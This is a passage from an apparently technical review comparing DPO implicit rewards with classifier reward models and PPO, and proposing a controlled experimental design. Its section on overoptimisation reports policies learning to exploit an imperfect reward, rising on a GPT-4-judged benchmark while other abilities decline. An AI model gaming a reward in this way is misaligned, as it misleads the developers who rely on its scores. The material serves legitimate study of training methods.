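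The gap between PPO and DPO varied widely between categories. In coding, PPO led by 2.9 points, mostly because DPO made the model worse. The DPO policies trained on StackExchange and Nectar fell to 42.4 and 39.0, from the starting model's 45.1, while every PPO policy stayed above 45. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO led by 1.3 points in reasoning, which may be because its policies were far more likely to reason step by step when given a maths problem.

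The order was the same when the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter classifier 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter classifier 65.8. But training a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO took three days, after about ten hours of classifier training, while DPO took nine hours. Many developers at the time could reasonably decide that a gain of about one point wasn't worth the extra training time.

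### Fresh responses and extra prompts

The Tülu 2.5 models that Liu and colleagues scored on RM-Bench come from this project. On all four datasets they compared, DPO's implicit reward ranked responses more accurately than the classifier did. Yet PPO with a classifier produced a slightly better policy on the same datasets. If RM-Bench is a fair test of these scorers, something other than a more accurate reward must explain PPO's lead.

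One possible explanation is that PPO trains on text the policy has just written. Ivison and colleagues tested this indirectly when, to speed up PPO, they had the policy write responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. The policy had therefore changed slightly by the time it learned from the later responses. Training took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. The drop is in the expected direction, but at 0.6 points it is barely larger than the unexplained 0.5-point gap between the two figures for PPO on UltraFeedback.

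Swamy and colleagues removed PPO from the comparison. In their summarisation experiments, they trained every policy using DPO with the same settings and changed only the preference pairs. Offline DPO used the human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a classifier trained on the human-labelled pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps. Online DPO won by the 10 to 12 points mentioned earlier, so the advantage of the classifier route doesn't depend on PPO.

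Swamy and colleagues doubt that fresh responses explain this, because the classifier's labels on them add no information about human preferences. They also point out that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from the current one.

However, one of their experiments suggests that fresh responses matter a good deal. They replaced the human-labeled pairs, whose summaries came from many different policies, with pairs written by the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4o picked the better summary in each pair. Offline DPO on these pairs did about as well as online DPO from the same starting model, so using a classifier brought no advantage when the original pairs were the policy's own text. Fresh responses could also plausibly help without adding new information, because much of a DPO update on another model's text concerns only that model's phrasing.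 The experiment is not conclusive, because GPT-4o both labeled the pairs and judged the final summaries, which may have helped offline DPO in particular.

A further round of training with online DPO improved the offline DPO policy. This round used both new summaries and labels from a classifier, so either could explain the improvement.

Extra prompts contributed much less. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO by adding unlabeled ones, and the win rate hardly changed. Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with maths and coding prompts, and average scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four classifiers. With Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the average much more, from 65.8 to 58.9.

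Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test and the classifier was strong. The starting model solved 46% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter classifier raised this to 62% with prompts from GSM8K's training set and to 58% with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts. With the 13-billion-parameter classifier trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse when it used any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, perhaps because the classifier scored answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. Ordinary DPO cannot use unlabeled prompts, so the classifier route has an advantage in these limited conditions.

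### Iterative DPO with either reward

To measure the effect of the reward, researchers have to keep the fresh responses and change only the labelling method. Iterative DPO allows this because they can use either a classifier or the DPO model's implicit reward to label new responses as chosen or rejected.

Using Gemma 2B, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts, using the classifier as the reward in one run and the DPO policy in the other. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with Pythia 2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogues. In each round the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, so iterative and offline DPO used the same number of prompts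 in total. They judged the results with their golden reward model and averaged the win rates against the starting model's responses and against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Training | Lin and colleagues, win rate (%) | Zhang and colleagues, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 10.09 | 63.26 |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward | 11.13 | 66.76 |
| Iterative DPO, classifier | 13.86 | 72.69 |

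Iterating with the implicit reward helped in both experiments, but iterating with a classifier helped more. The gain from the first row to the second, which involves no classifier, is 28% of the total gain in Lin and colleagues' experiment and 37% in Zhang and colleagues'. On these figures, the classifier's labels provide roughly two thirds of the benefit of iterative DPO, and fresh responses (with new prompts, in Lin and colleagues' case) provide the rest.

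That split probably favours the classifier too much. Zhang and colleagues' DPO models may have stopped training too early, and the golden model that scored their policies was also a classifier. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, almost all the gain came in the first round, which raised the win rate to 13.56% with the classifier and 11.02% with the implicit reward. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions, so some of the difference could be chance. More importantly, the implicit reward tends to be higher for long responses. If Lin and colleagues used it without correcting for length, as their description suggests, they tested a weak form of it.

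### Passing a classifier's probabilities to DPO

If much of the benefit comes from the classifier's judgement, a developer might be able to get some of it without generating new responses. Zhang and colleagues proposed Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) to do this.

They first train a classifier on the preference pairs and have it score the same pairs. Let $\hat p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen response being better. DP3O mixes this with the original label to get a target

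$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

and trains the policy with the loss for soft labels given earlier, using $t$ as the probability that the chosen response is better. With $\alpha=1$ the target is always 1, which is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha=0$ the policy learns only from the classifier's probabilities.

Suppose the classifier gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of 0.7 of being preferred, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target $t$ is then 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the margin in implicit rewards, $\hat m$, is $\log(0.85/0.15)$, or about 1.7. The update from a pair is proportional to $t-\sigma(\hat m)$, so training lowers the margin if it rises above 1.7. If the pair looks mislabeled, with a $\hat p$ of 0.2, the target margin falls to about 0.4. With the same $\hat p$ and $\alpha=0$, it becomes about −1.4, which reverses the label.

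A single preference label is partly random, and training on the true probability instead would remove that randomness. Zhang and colleagues prove that this gives a loss with the same or lower variance than training on single labels. But soft labels from a classifier are only estimates of the true probabilities, and the paper's bound on the policy's error includes a penalty that grows with the classifier's error, so soft labels are worth using if the classifier is accurate enough.

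In the experiment with the golden reward model, DP3O reached an average win rate of 67.95%, up from DPO's 63.26%. That gain was about half that of iterative DPO, which reached 72.69%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Training took 0.92 hours for DPO, 1.55 for DP3O and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Iterative DPO with soft labels had the highest win rate, at 74.25%.

The information in the soft labels matters as well as their softness. A variant of DPO that softens every label by the same amount scored 54.67%, worse than plain DPO. The policy was also worse when a DPO model supplied the probabilities instead of a classifier. Neither version used fresh responses, so this second result is good evidence that the classifier judged these pairs better.

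The gains were smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% with Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, though Llama's uncorrected win rate fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO figures from another group's paper, so some of these differences may come from how the two groups trained their models.

### Bootstrapping from implicit rewards

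*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* makes the best case for doing without a classifier. Its method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt and uses its own implicit reward to pick the best and the worst. It is then trained with DPO on an equal mix of these pairs and pairs from the original dataset, which limits how far its own mistakes can shift it. In the second round, the model from the first round scores the responses, with the starting model as the reference.

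These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Training | Zephyr 7B β | Llama 3 8B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| Offline DPO on the original data, two more rounds | 4.96 | 21.04 |
| The model prompted to judge its own responses, two rounds | 14.14 | 21.80 |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.71 | 27.55 |

DICE improved both models by at least eight points without new labels. The Llama model's score on Arena-Hard rose from 22.3 to 39.1. Improvement did not continue beyond three rounds.

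DICE corrects the implicit reward for length by subtracting $\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response. It picks the value of $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected responses about equally long on average. In a single round with Zephyr on newly generated pairs alone, this raised the win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876. Without a correction, the implicit reward was hardly worth using, so length may partly explain its weak results in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

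The same study also compared the implicit reward with a classifier as a source of labels. Both were trained from the same Mistral 7B model on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time and the classifier 62.4%. Another classifier, trained on 555,000 pairs, reached 65.6%. Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, and the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

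The choice of test pairs probably explains some of this result. The pairs came from the dataset that DICE had built, so each consisted of the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked highest and lowest out of 16. The implicit reward therefore gave the two responses in each pair very different scores, while the classifier may have scored many of them about equally. A fairer test would draw pairs at random from the 16 responses, or include pairs that the classifier had picked. The study also did not train a policy with the classifier's labels, so it cannot show that DICE would have beaten the same procedure with a classifier.

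Still, the results show that implicit rewards can usefully label new data. A developer who has a DPO model but no classifier can use these labels to improve the model further, provided they correct for length.

### Scores for single steps

An implicit reward can also score part of a response, which a standard classifier doesn't do. The formula for the optimal policy shows what such a partial score means. Recall that $q^*(y_t)$ is a kind of average of the rewards the response might still earn after token $y_t$. Under the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a single token is then

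$$\hat r_t = q^*(y_t) - q^*(y_{t-1})$$

so it equals the change in the response's prospects due to that token. When we add up the tokens of one step in a solution, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the value after the step minus the value before it. If a maths solution has a value of 0.6 before a step and 0.1 after it, the step gets −0.5, and the mistake is probably there.

In theory, DPO provides step-by-step feedback without step-by-step labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes how Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this idea, training a DPO model to supply rewards for individual tokens during PPO.

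The formula holds for the optimal policy, but the DPO loss depends only on the total for each response. If a policy gives a wrong solution a total of −0.5, the loss is the same whether the penalty falls on the faulty step or on the last sentence. With limited data, nothing forces the penalty onto the faulty step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, the April 2026 paper on learning the value of unfinished responses, reports that DPO's implicit reward was worse than an explicit reward model at finding faulty steps, possibly for this reason.

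### Does pairwise accuracy predict policy quality?

Most comparisons of DPO and classifiers as scorers report pairwise accuracy, so it matters whether higher accuracy leads to better policies. Ivison and colleagues trained four classifiers of different accuracy and ran PPO against each, using the same starting model (Tülu 2 13B) and the UltraFeedback prompts. The mixed data combined UltraFeedback with five other datasets, about 260,000 pairs in total. The best-of-16 column shows how much results on a smaller set of benchmarks improved when the classifier picked the best of 16 responses from the starting model.

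| Classifier | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | PPO policy, average | PPO policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The mixed data raised the smaller classifier's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with that classifier was slightly worse. Best-of-16 better indicated which policy was best, but it also ranked the others incorrectly. At both sizes, the classifier trained only on UltraFeedback produced the better policy. The PPO prompts also came from UltraFeedback, so a classifier's accuracy on those prompts may matter more than its accuracy on a broad benchmark. However, the policies differ by at most 1.2 points, so their exact order is uncertain.

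Liu and colleagues found that reward models' scores on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies trained against those models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-value for the first figure was 0.07, which implies only about a dozen policies. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.85, so the data can't show that RM-Bench is the better predictor.

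*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* trained policies using different reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the policies' answers, collecting 12,190 votes. Among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The human votes make this the most relevant of these tests for chat, but it too covers only a few reward models.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a loose connection. Razin and colleagues showed in another paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), that reinforcement learning also needs the reward to vary enough across the responses the policy actually writes. A simple case makes the point. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score $s_i$ for each possible response, and its probabilities $\pi_i$ are proportional to $e^{s_i}$. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference model, the gradient of the average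 reward $\bar r$ is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial s_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

If all likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly learns. If one classifier scores two equally likely responses 1.01 and 1.00, and another scores them 2 and 0, both may rank the responses correctly, but the second produces a gradient 200 times as large. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out. The spread also depends on which responses the policy tends to produce, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

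Best-of-N sampling and ordinary iterative DPO use only the order of the reward scores, so the spread of the scores doesn't matter as long as the best and worst responses are identified correctly. For these uses, accuracy on the policy's own responses is close to the right measure. PPO's results also depend heavily on the spread, which a comparison of DPO and classifiers by pairwise accuracy alone leaves out.

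### When optimisation goes too far

A policy that trains for too long against an imperfect reward learns to produce responses that the reward overrates. Ivison and colleagues observed this over three passes of PPO against their best classifier, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose throughout, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half a pass, and scores on GSM8K peaked after one. The classifier was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so the policy could keep improving on that benchmark by matching those preferences while its other abilities declined.

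Weakening the penalty for diverging from the reference model had a similar effect. Overall performance dropped sharply with the 13-billion-parameter classifier but improved with the 70-billion-parameter one. A larger classifier may therefore be worth using for its robustness, even if it improves average performance only a little.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels show that a poor classifier can cause iterative DPO to make a policy much worse. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the policy's responses beat the starting model's only 24.4% of the time after the first round and 16.8% after the third. A classifier that picked at random should have left the policy at roughly 50%. This one must have been wrong in a consistent way, and each round then strengthened the error. Offline DPO on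 the same noisy labels stayed at 52.1% because it doesn't use the classifier.

DPO can also fail without a classifier. In the bootstrapping study, one extra round of offline DPO on the original data raised Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 13.4%. A second round reduced it to 5.0%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 14.1 to 1.9. The researchers suggest overfitting and stale data as causes. The Llama model did not collapse under the same treatment, so the point at which extra rounds become harmful evidently varies between models.

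If a policy has learned to exploit a classifier, developers can collect human labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the classifier. Failures are harder to notice with offline DPO, because the loss can keep falling on the training pairs while the policy's responses get worse. Developers have to generate responses and test them to detect the decline.

### What developers of open models do

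Meta's developers used a reward model to select responses for Llama 3 and DPO to train the policy, so it can correctly be listed under either route. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the most capable models almost always came from a two-stage procedure with a reward model, and they counted Llama 3 among them. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct as a DPO model.

Later open models also mix the methods. The developers of Olmo 3 (2025) used DPO after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning without a DPO stage. A model trained on human preferences provided the rewards for open-ended requests with no reference answer. DeepSeek's developers took a similar approach with DeepSeek-R1 (2025), using fixed rules to reward correct maths and code, and reward models for helpfulness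 and harmlessness.

A program can often check answers in maths and coding, so developers need neither a classifier nor an implicit reward to tell which are correct. The choice between the two matters most for requests such as advice, explanations and creative writing, which no program can check.

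## What a fuller comparison would need to test

RM-Bench and the controlled studies give conflicting results on which method scores responses better, and they differ in too many ways to tell why. This table lists what each of the four main comparisons held fixed or varied.

| | Liu and colleagues (Tülu 2.5) | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
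| Starting models | Tülu 2 13B | Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B | six, with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B |
| Training data | four datasets | three datasets | UltraFeedback or RewardMATH | HH-RLHF responses with artificial labels |
| Amount of data | up to about 60,000 pairs | whole datasets, 22,000 pairs or more | 2,000 or 1,000 pairs | about 4,700 pairs |
| Tuning | none, models as released | 9 settings for the classifier and 27 for DPO, on UltraFeedback only | same settings for both, alternatives checked on one model | one setting per method |
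| Reference model | left out of scoring in one test | always used | left out of training in one test | always used |
| Seeds | one released model per method | three | three | one result per setting |
| Label noise | unknown | unknown | unknown | known, with up to 45% of labels flipped |
| Shift in the test data | style | source, prompts, responses | wording, language, subject | newly generated responses |
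| Policy trained | yes, with DPO and PPO | yes, with iterative DPO | no | yes, with offline and iterative DPO |

A fuller comparison would need to vary the amount of data within one dataset, which would help to explain why Lin and Razin disagree about familiar pairs. None of the four studies did this, and Shi and colleagues did it only with GPT-2 Large. It would also need to test larger models, because the largest in the table has 13 billion parameters, while Zhou and Li test reward models with up to 685 billion.

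### One checkpoint and identical pairs

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, trained on example answers but not on preferences, and DPO should also use it as its reference model. This checkpoint needn't be trained on many example answers. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with seven related methods and found that most reached at least 95% of their full score with only 5 to 10% of the example answers. Part of the experiment should also start from a checkpoint with earlier preference training, since the choice of starting model matters even within one family.

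Both methods should be trained on identical pairs in the same order. Changing the seed would still affect them unequally, because a classifier starts with a random output layer and a DPO model has no new layer. Drawing a fresh subset of the pairs for each seed, and training both methods on it, would better show how much the results depend on chance.

A reasonable grid has six model families, four datasets, three amounts of data and three rates of label noise. The amounts could be 2,000 pairs (as in Razin's chat experiments), 20,000 and 60,000 (close to the Tülu 2.5 limit). With two methods and five seeds, the grid requires 2,160 training runs. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-parameter classifier on 100,000 pairs and 36 to train a 7-billion-parameter one. At those rates, one pass over the data for the whole grid would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours with the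 smaller models and 21,000 with the larger ones, before any tuning.

Running the full grid at 70 billion parameters or more would be needlessly expensive. Researchers could run it with small models, then repeat the most informative combinations at 8 billion, 70 billion and the largest size they can afford. The trend across sizes matters more than any single result, because a classifier lead that shrinks steadily with size would hardly interest developers of current models.

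### Labels with a known error rate

To control label noise, researchers need to know the true preference probabilities. Zhang and colleagues got them from a golden reward model and then flipped a share $\epsilon$ of the labels at random. If $p^*$ is the true probability that the first response wins, the observed labels favour it with probability

$$p^\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)\,p^* + \epsilon\,(1-p^*)$$

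If the first response wins with probability $p^* = 0.8$ before any labels are flipped, and each label is flipped with probability $\epsilon = 0.3$, it wins 62% of the time. Even with no flips ($\epsilon = 0$), it loses one label in five, so some labels still mark the worse response as better.

A golden model that is itself a classifier may favour classifiers, so a fuller comparison would need labels from several sources, such as a large classifier, the implicit reward of a large DPO model, and a program that checks answers. If each method wins when its own kind of model supplied the labels, the experiment has measured how similar the method is to the labelling model. If one method leads with all three sources, the result would be much more convincing.

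The grid should also include a few runs with completely random labels, which a model can fit only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues' classifier failed to memorise such labels in three passes through the data, but Razin's classifiers fitted nearly all their real labels in five. Training models with both methods until they memorise the random labels, and counting the passes, would show whether classifiers resist memorisation or just take longer.

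### Equal tuning budgets

Using the same learning rate for both methods does not treat them equally, because beta affects how fast DPO's implicit reward changes but does not appear in the classifier's formula. Under plain gradient descent, one step changes the implicit reward in proportion to beta squared. Razin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update to a similar size whatever the gradient, so the change is proportional to beta instead. Early in training, a DPO model's rewards therefore change about ten times as fast with a beta of 0.1 as with a beta of 0.01 at the same learning rate.

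Each method needs its own hyperparameter search, and the two searches should be the same size. Lin tried three times as many settings for DPO as for the classifier because DPO has an extra hyperparameter, beta. A fairer budget would be 36 trials each. For DPO, these could cover four learning rates, three values of beta and one to three passes through the training data. For the classifier, they could cover six learning rates, two regularisation strengths and the same numbers of passes.

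Trying more settings also makes the best one look better by chance. If all settings were equally good and each validation score had an independent error of one point, the best of 27 settings would appear about 2.0 points better than average, and the best of nine about 1.5. Researchers should therefore choose settings on one set of pairs and report accuracy on another. They should also repeat the search for each dataset and model size.

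Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for every method in their main comparisons. After tuning, many published advantages over DPO disappeared, and no method clearly beat it. Their study did not include classifiers, but the gaps between classifiers and DPO are often only a few points, so careful tuning could plausibly erase them.

Developers can use a tuned comparison to choose between the methods. It is less useful for explaining why their results differ, because the best model from each method may have fitted its training pairs to a different degree. A second comparison should match the models on training loss, as Razin did.

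### Four kinds of test pairs

The first test set should contain held-out pairs from the training source. Each of the other three should differ from the first in only one way and be built from those pairs where possible.

A fuller comparison would need several paraphrases of each response, keeping about three quarters, half and a quarter of its original words, instead of the single heavy rewording that Razin and colleagues used. A scorer that depends on particular words should become steadily less accurate as fewer of them remain. The prompts need rewording too. Zhou and Li count how often a scorer ranks four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. This consistency is separate from accuracy, since a scorer can give the same wrong order each time.

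A fuller comparison should introduce new domains in stages. Lin tested new prompts and new responses separately, on different datasets. A complete design would test all four combinations of old or new prompts and familiar or unfamiliar response writers, to show whether the harm from the two changes adds up or is greater when they occur together. The new prompts should preferably be unpublished, like most of those in RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues also checked for overlap with twenty common benchmarks.

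To test the effect of style, researchers could rewrite each response in the held-out pairs in the three styles RM-Bench uses. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, whereas RM-Bench also has different prompts and response writers, so this test would separate the effect of style from the effects of those differences. People would have to check a sample of the rewrites, because a model that condenses a good answer may drop what made it good.

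### What to measure besides pairwise accuracy

A method could lead on pairwise accuracy and still be the worse choice, for several reasons.

A fuller comparison would need to test calibration. Two scorers could each rank 75% of pairs correctly, with the first always giving its preferred response a probability of 0.75 and the second always giving it 0.99. The first would have an average loss of 0.56 and the second 1.16, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. Anyone who trains a policy on predicted probabilities, as DP3O does, would want the first. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and actual accuracy. It is 0.00 for the first scorer and 0.24 for the second.

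Good accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. Zhang and colleagues' classifier predicted most of an artificial judge's choices correctly but had a calibration error of 0.24. Researchers should fit one scaling factor per model on validation pairs before they compute any probabilities, because otherwise the comparison would depend partly on the choice of beta.

Reward margins matter for a similar reason. Malik and colleagues include questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose it gives "red" 5, "green" 1 and "brown" 0. The ranking is correct, but a policy trained on these scores would gain 4 points by switching from green to red and only 1 by switching from brown to green, so it would learn to say "red" every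 time. DPO's smaller margins in Razin's experiments might be an advantage if they come with less spread among equally good answers, but nobody has measured this.

Length bias can inflate accuracy on ordinary test sets. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, a scorer that always picks the longer one is 60% accurate. Researchers should test on equal numbers of pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is, and report accuracy separately for each group. They should also score DPO with and without a length correction, since the correction takes little compute and a developer who used the implicit reward in practice would probably apply it.

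Rare mistakes matter much more when a scorer picks the best of many samples than when it compares pairs. A scorer that wildly overrates one response in a hundred and ranks all the others perfectly loses at most two points of pairwise accuracy. But when it picks the best of 64 samples, it chooses an overrated response 47% of the time, because that is how often the samples include at least one. A second scorer with 95% pairwise accuracy, whose mistakes are all between nearly equal responses, would be much more useful. Zhou and Li also warn that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily lead to good best-of-N selection. Their best model got 70% of pairs right but found the best of four responses only 49% of the time.

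Researchers should measure all of this on the policy's own responses as well as on fixed test sets. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on other text may be misleading.

### Policies after equal compute

The last measure is the quality of the trained policy. Offline DPO, iterative DPO with each kind of reward, and PPO with a classifier should all start from the shared checkpoint and get the same total compute, including the compute for training the classifier. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO took about nine times as long as DPO, so DPO users could have used the time saved for more tuning or a larger model. A method that produces a slightly worse policy in a ninth of the time may produce the better one when both get the same compute.

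A fuller comparison should report each policy's KL divergence from the reference model alongside its win rate, since a policy may look better only because training moved it further from the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot quality against divergence for each method, which shows whether one policy is better than another at the same divergence. The final judge should not be the source of the training labels or one of the scorers under test, and people should judge at least a few of the comparisons.

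A further test would use each scorer to train a policy from another model family. Malik and colleagues found that results can get much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages. It is not known whether this affects DPO scorers more than classifiers. The answer matters to developers who download a reward model and apply it to their own policy.

### How many test pairs and how many seeds

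Suppose the classifier and the DPO model disagree in correctness on 20% of test pairs, meaning that exactly one of them ranks the pair correctly. Only these pairs can reveal which is more accurate. If the classifier is truly 3 points better, it alone is right on 11.5% of all pairs and the DPO model alone on 8.5%. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% level, researchers need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q}{d^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.20}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}740$$

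test pairs, where $q$ is the share of disagreements and $d$ is the difference in accuracy. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A 1-point difference would take nearly 16,000 pairs. With 200 pairs, as in each of Razin's test sets, one classifier and one DPO model would have to differ by almost 9 points.

Pairs that share a prompt, such as RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt, are not independent tests. Similarly, three paraphrases of each of 200 pairs are closer to 200 independent tests than to 600. The usual solution is to resample whole prompts when estimating the uncertainty.

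This calculation applies to two particular trained models. A claim about the methods must also allow for variation between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$, and each method has $k$ seeds, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n} + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

If $s$ is 2 points, the standard error with three seeds and 1,740 test pairs is 1.95 points. Three times as many seeds would lower it to 1.43 points. Ten times as many test pairs would lower it only to 1.67, because a larger test set does not reduce the second term.

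Results can vary a lot between seeds. Over Lin and colleagues' three seeds, the standard deviation on held-out pairs was mostly below 2 points. But for Gemma 7B trained on Chatbot Arena, it was 3.3 points for the classifier and 3.7 for DPO, so DPO's 2.1-point lead there could easily be due to chance. Even with unlimited test pairs, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4 seeds per method if the standard deviation is 1 point, 9 if it is 2 and 23 if it is 3.5. Five seeds per method would be enough for the steadier combinations of model and dataset, and a short pilot could identify those that need more.

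Running more seeds is no substitute for testing more model families. If the two methods were equally good in general, the same method would still come out ahead in all three of three families a quarter of the time by chance. With six families the probability is 3%, which is why the grid has six. Researchers should also name one main outcome in advance, because a grid this size will produce some striking differences by chance.

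### Which outcome would support which explanation

The rival explanations predict different patterns. "Deficit" in the table means how far DPO's accuracy is below the classifier's.

| Explanation | Supporting outcome | Outcome against it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO relies on particular words | The deficit grows as paraphrases keep fewer of the original words | The deficit is the same at every level of overlap |
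| Writing good answers is harder than recognising them | The deficit is large for long answers and disappears for two-word ones | The deficit does not depend on how hard the answers are to write |
| Unfinished responses mislead DPO | When the last sentence reverses an answer's meaning, a classifier that averages over all positions also does badly | Only DPO does badly |
| DPO needs more data | On familiar pairs, the deficit falls from about 10 points at 2,000 pairs to near zero at 60,000 | The deficit stays about the same |
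| The reference model helps DPO | DPO trained without one loses its lead on RM-Bench | It keeps the lead |
| Small edits favour DPO | DPO leads on pairs that differ by a few tokens, but not on separately written pairs about the same subjects | The lead is the same for both |

If DPO's deficit shrinks with more data, several explanations would fit. Extra pairs add more varied wording, which would help a model that relies on words, and more information about preferences. To separate these effects, researchers could compare training on 2,000 pairs, each in ten wordings, with training on 20,000 different pairs. The rewordings should remove most of the deficit if reliance on words causes it, but only the new pairs will help if DPO needs more information about what people prefer. Researchers must also train the classifier on the same reworded data, since it may benefit too.

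Testing the row on small edits would require pairs of answers in which only the size of the edit varies. For each question, a model could write a correct answer, a copy of it with one factual error, and a separate answer containing the same error. Comparing the correct answer with each of the other two would test the same knowledge in the same style. On RM-Bench, the chat pairs mostly test knowledge and the maths pairs mostly test reasoning, so the subject changes along with the way the errors were made.

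### One experiment to settle the conflict

A first step, which requires no training, could be to score the public Tülu 2.5 models on the test sets from the controlled studies. If the Tülu classifiers lead on those sets while the DPO models lead on RM-Bench, the tests measure different abilities and both sets of results may be right. If the DPO models lead on both, the explanation must be how these particular models were trained.

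The decisive step is to retrain both kinds of model from Tülu 2 13B on the four original datasets, with equal tuning budgets and at least nine seeds per method. RM-Bench's chat section is too small for this comparison, because a test with its 183 prompts could detect only differences of about 9 points or more if the models disagreed on a fifth of them. Liu and colleagues started with 519 prompts and kept 183, so at the same rate, a section of 1,740 prompts would require starting with about 4,900.

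If DPO's lead disappears after retraining, the released classifiers were probably weak or badly tuned, and the controlled studies are better evidence. If DPO still leads on RM-Bench but the classifiers do better on paraphrases and on chat data from other sources, developers should choose a method according to the errors they most need to catch. If DPO leads on all the tests, researchers should run the same recipe on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If classifiers lead in those smaller models, then which method works better depends on the starting model, perhaps on its size, and the earlier experiments are weak evidence about the models developers train today.
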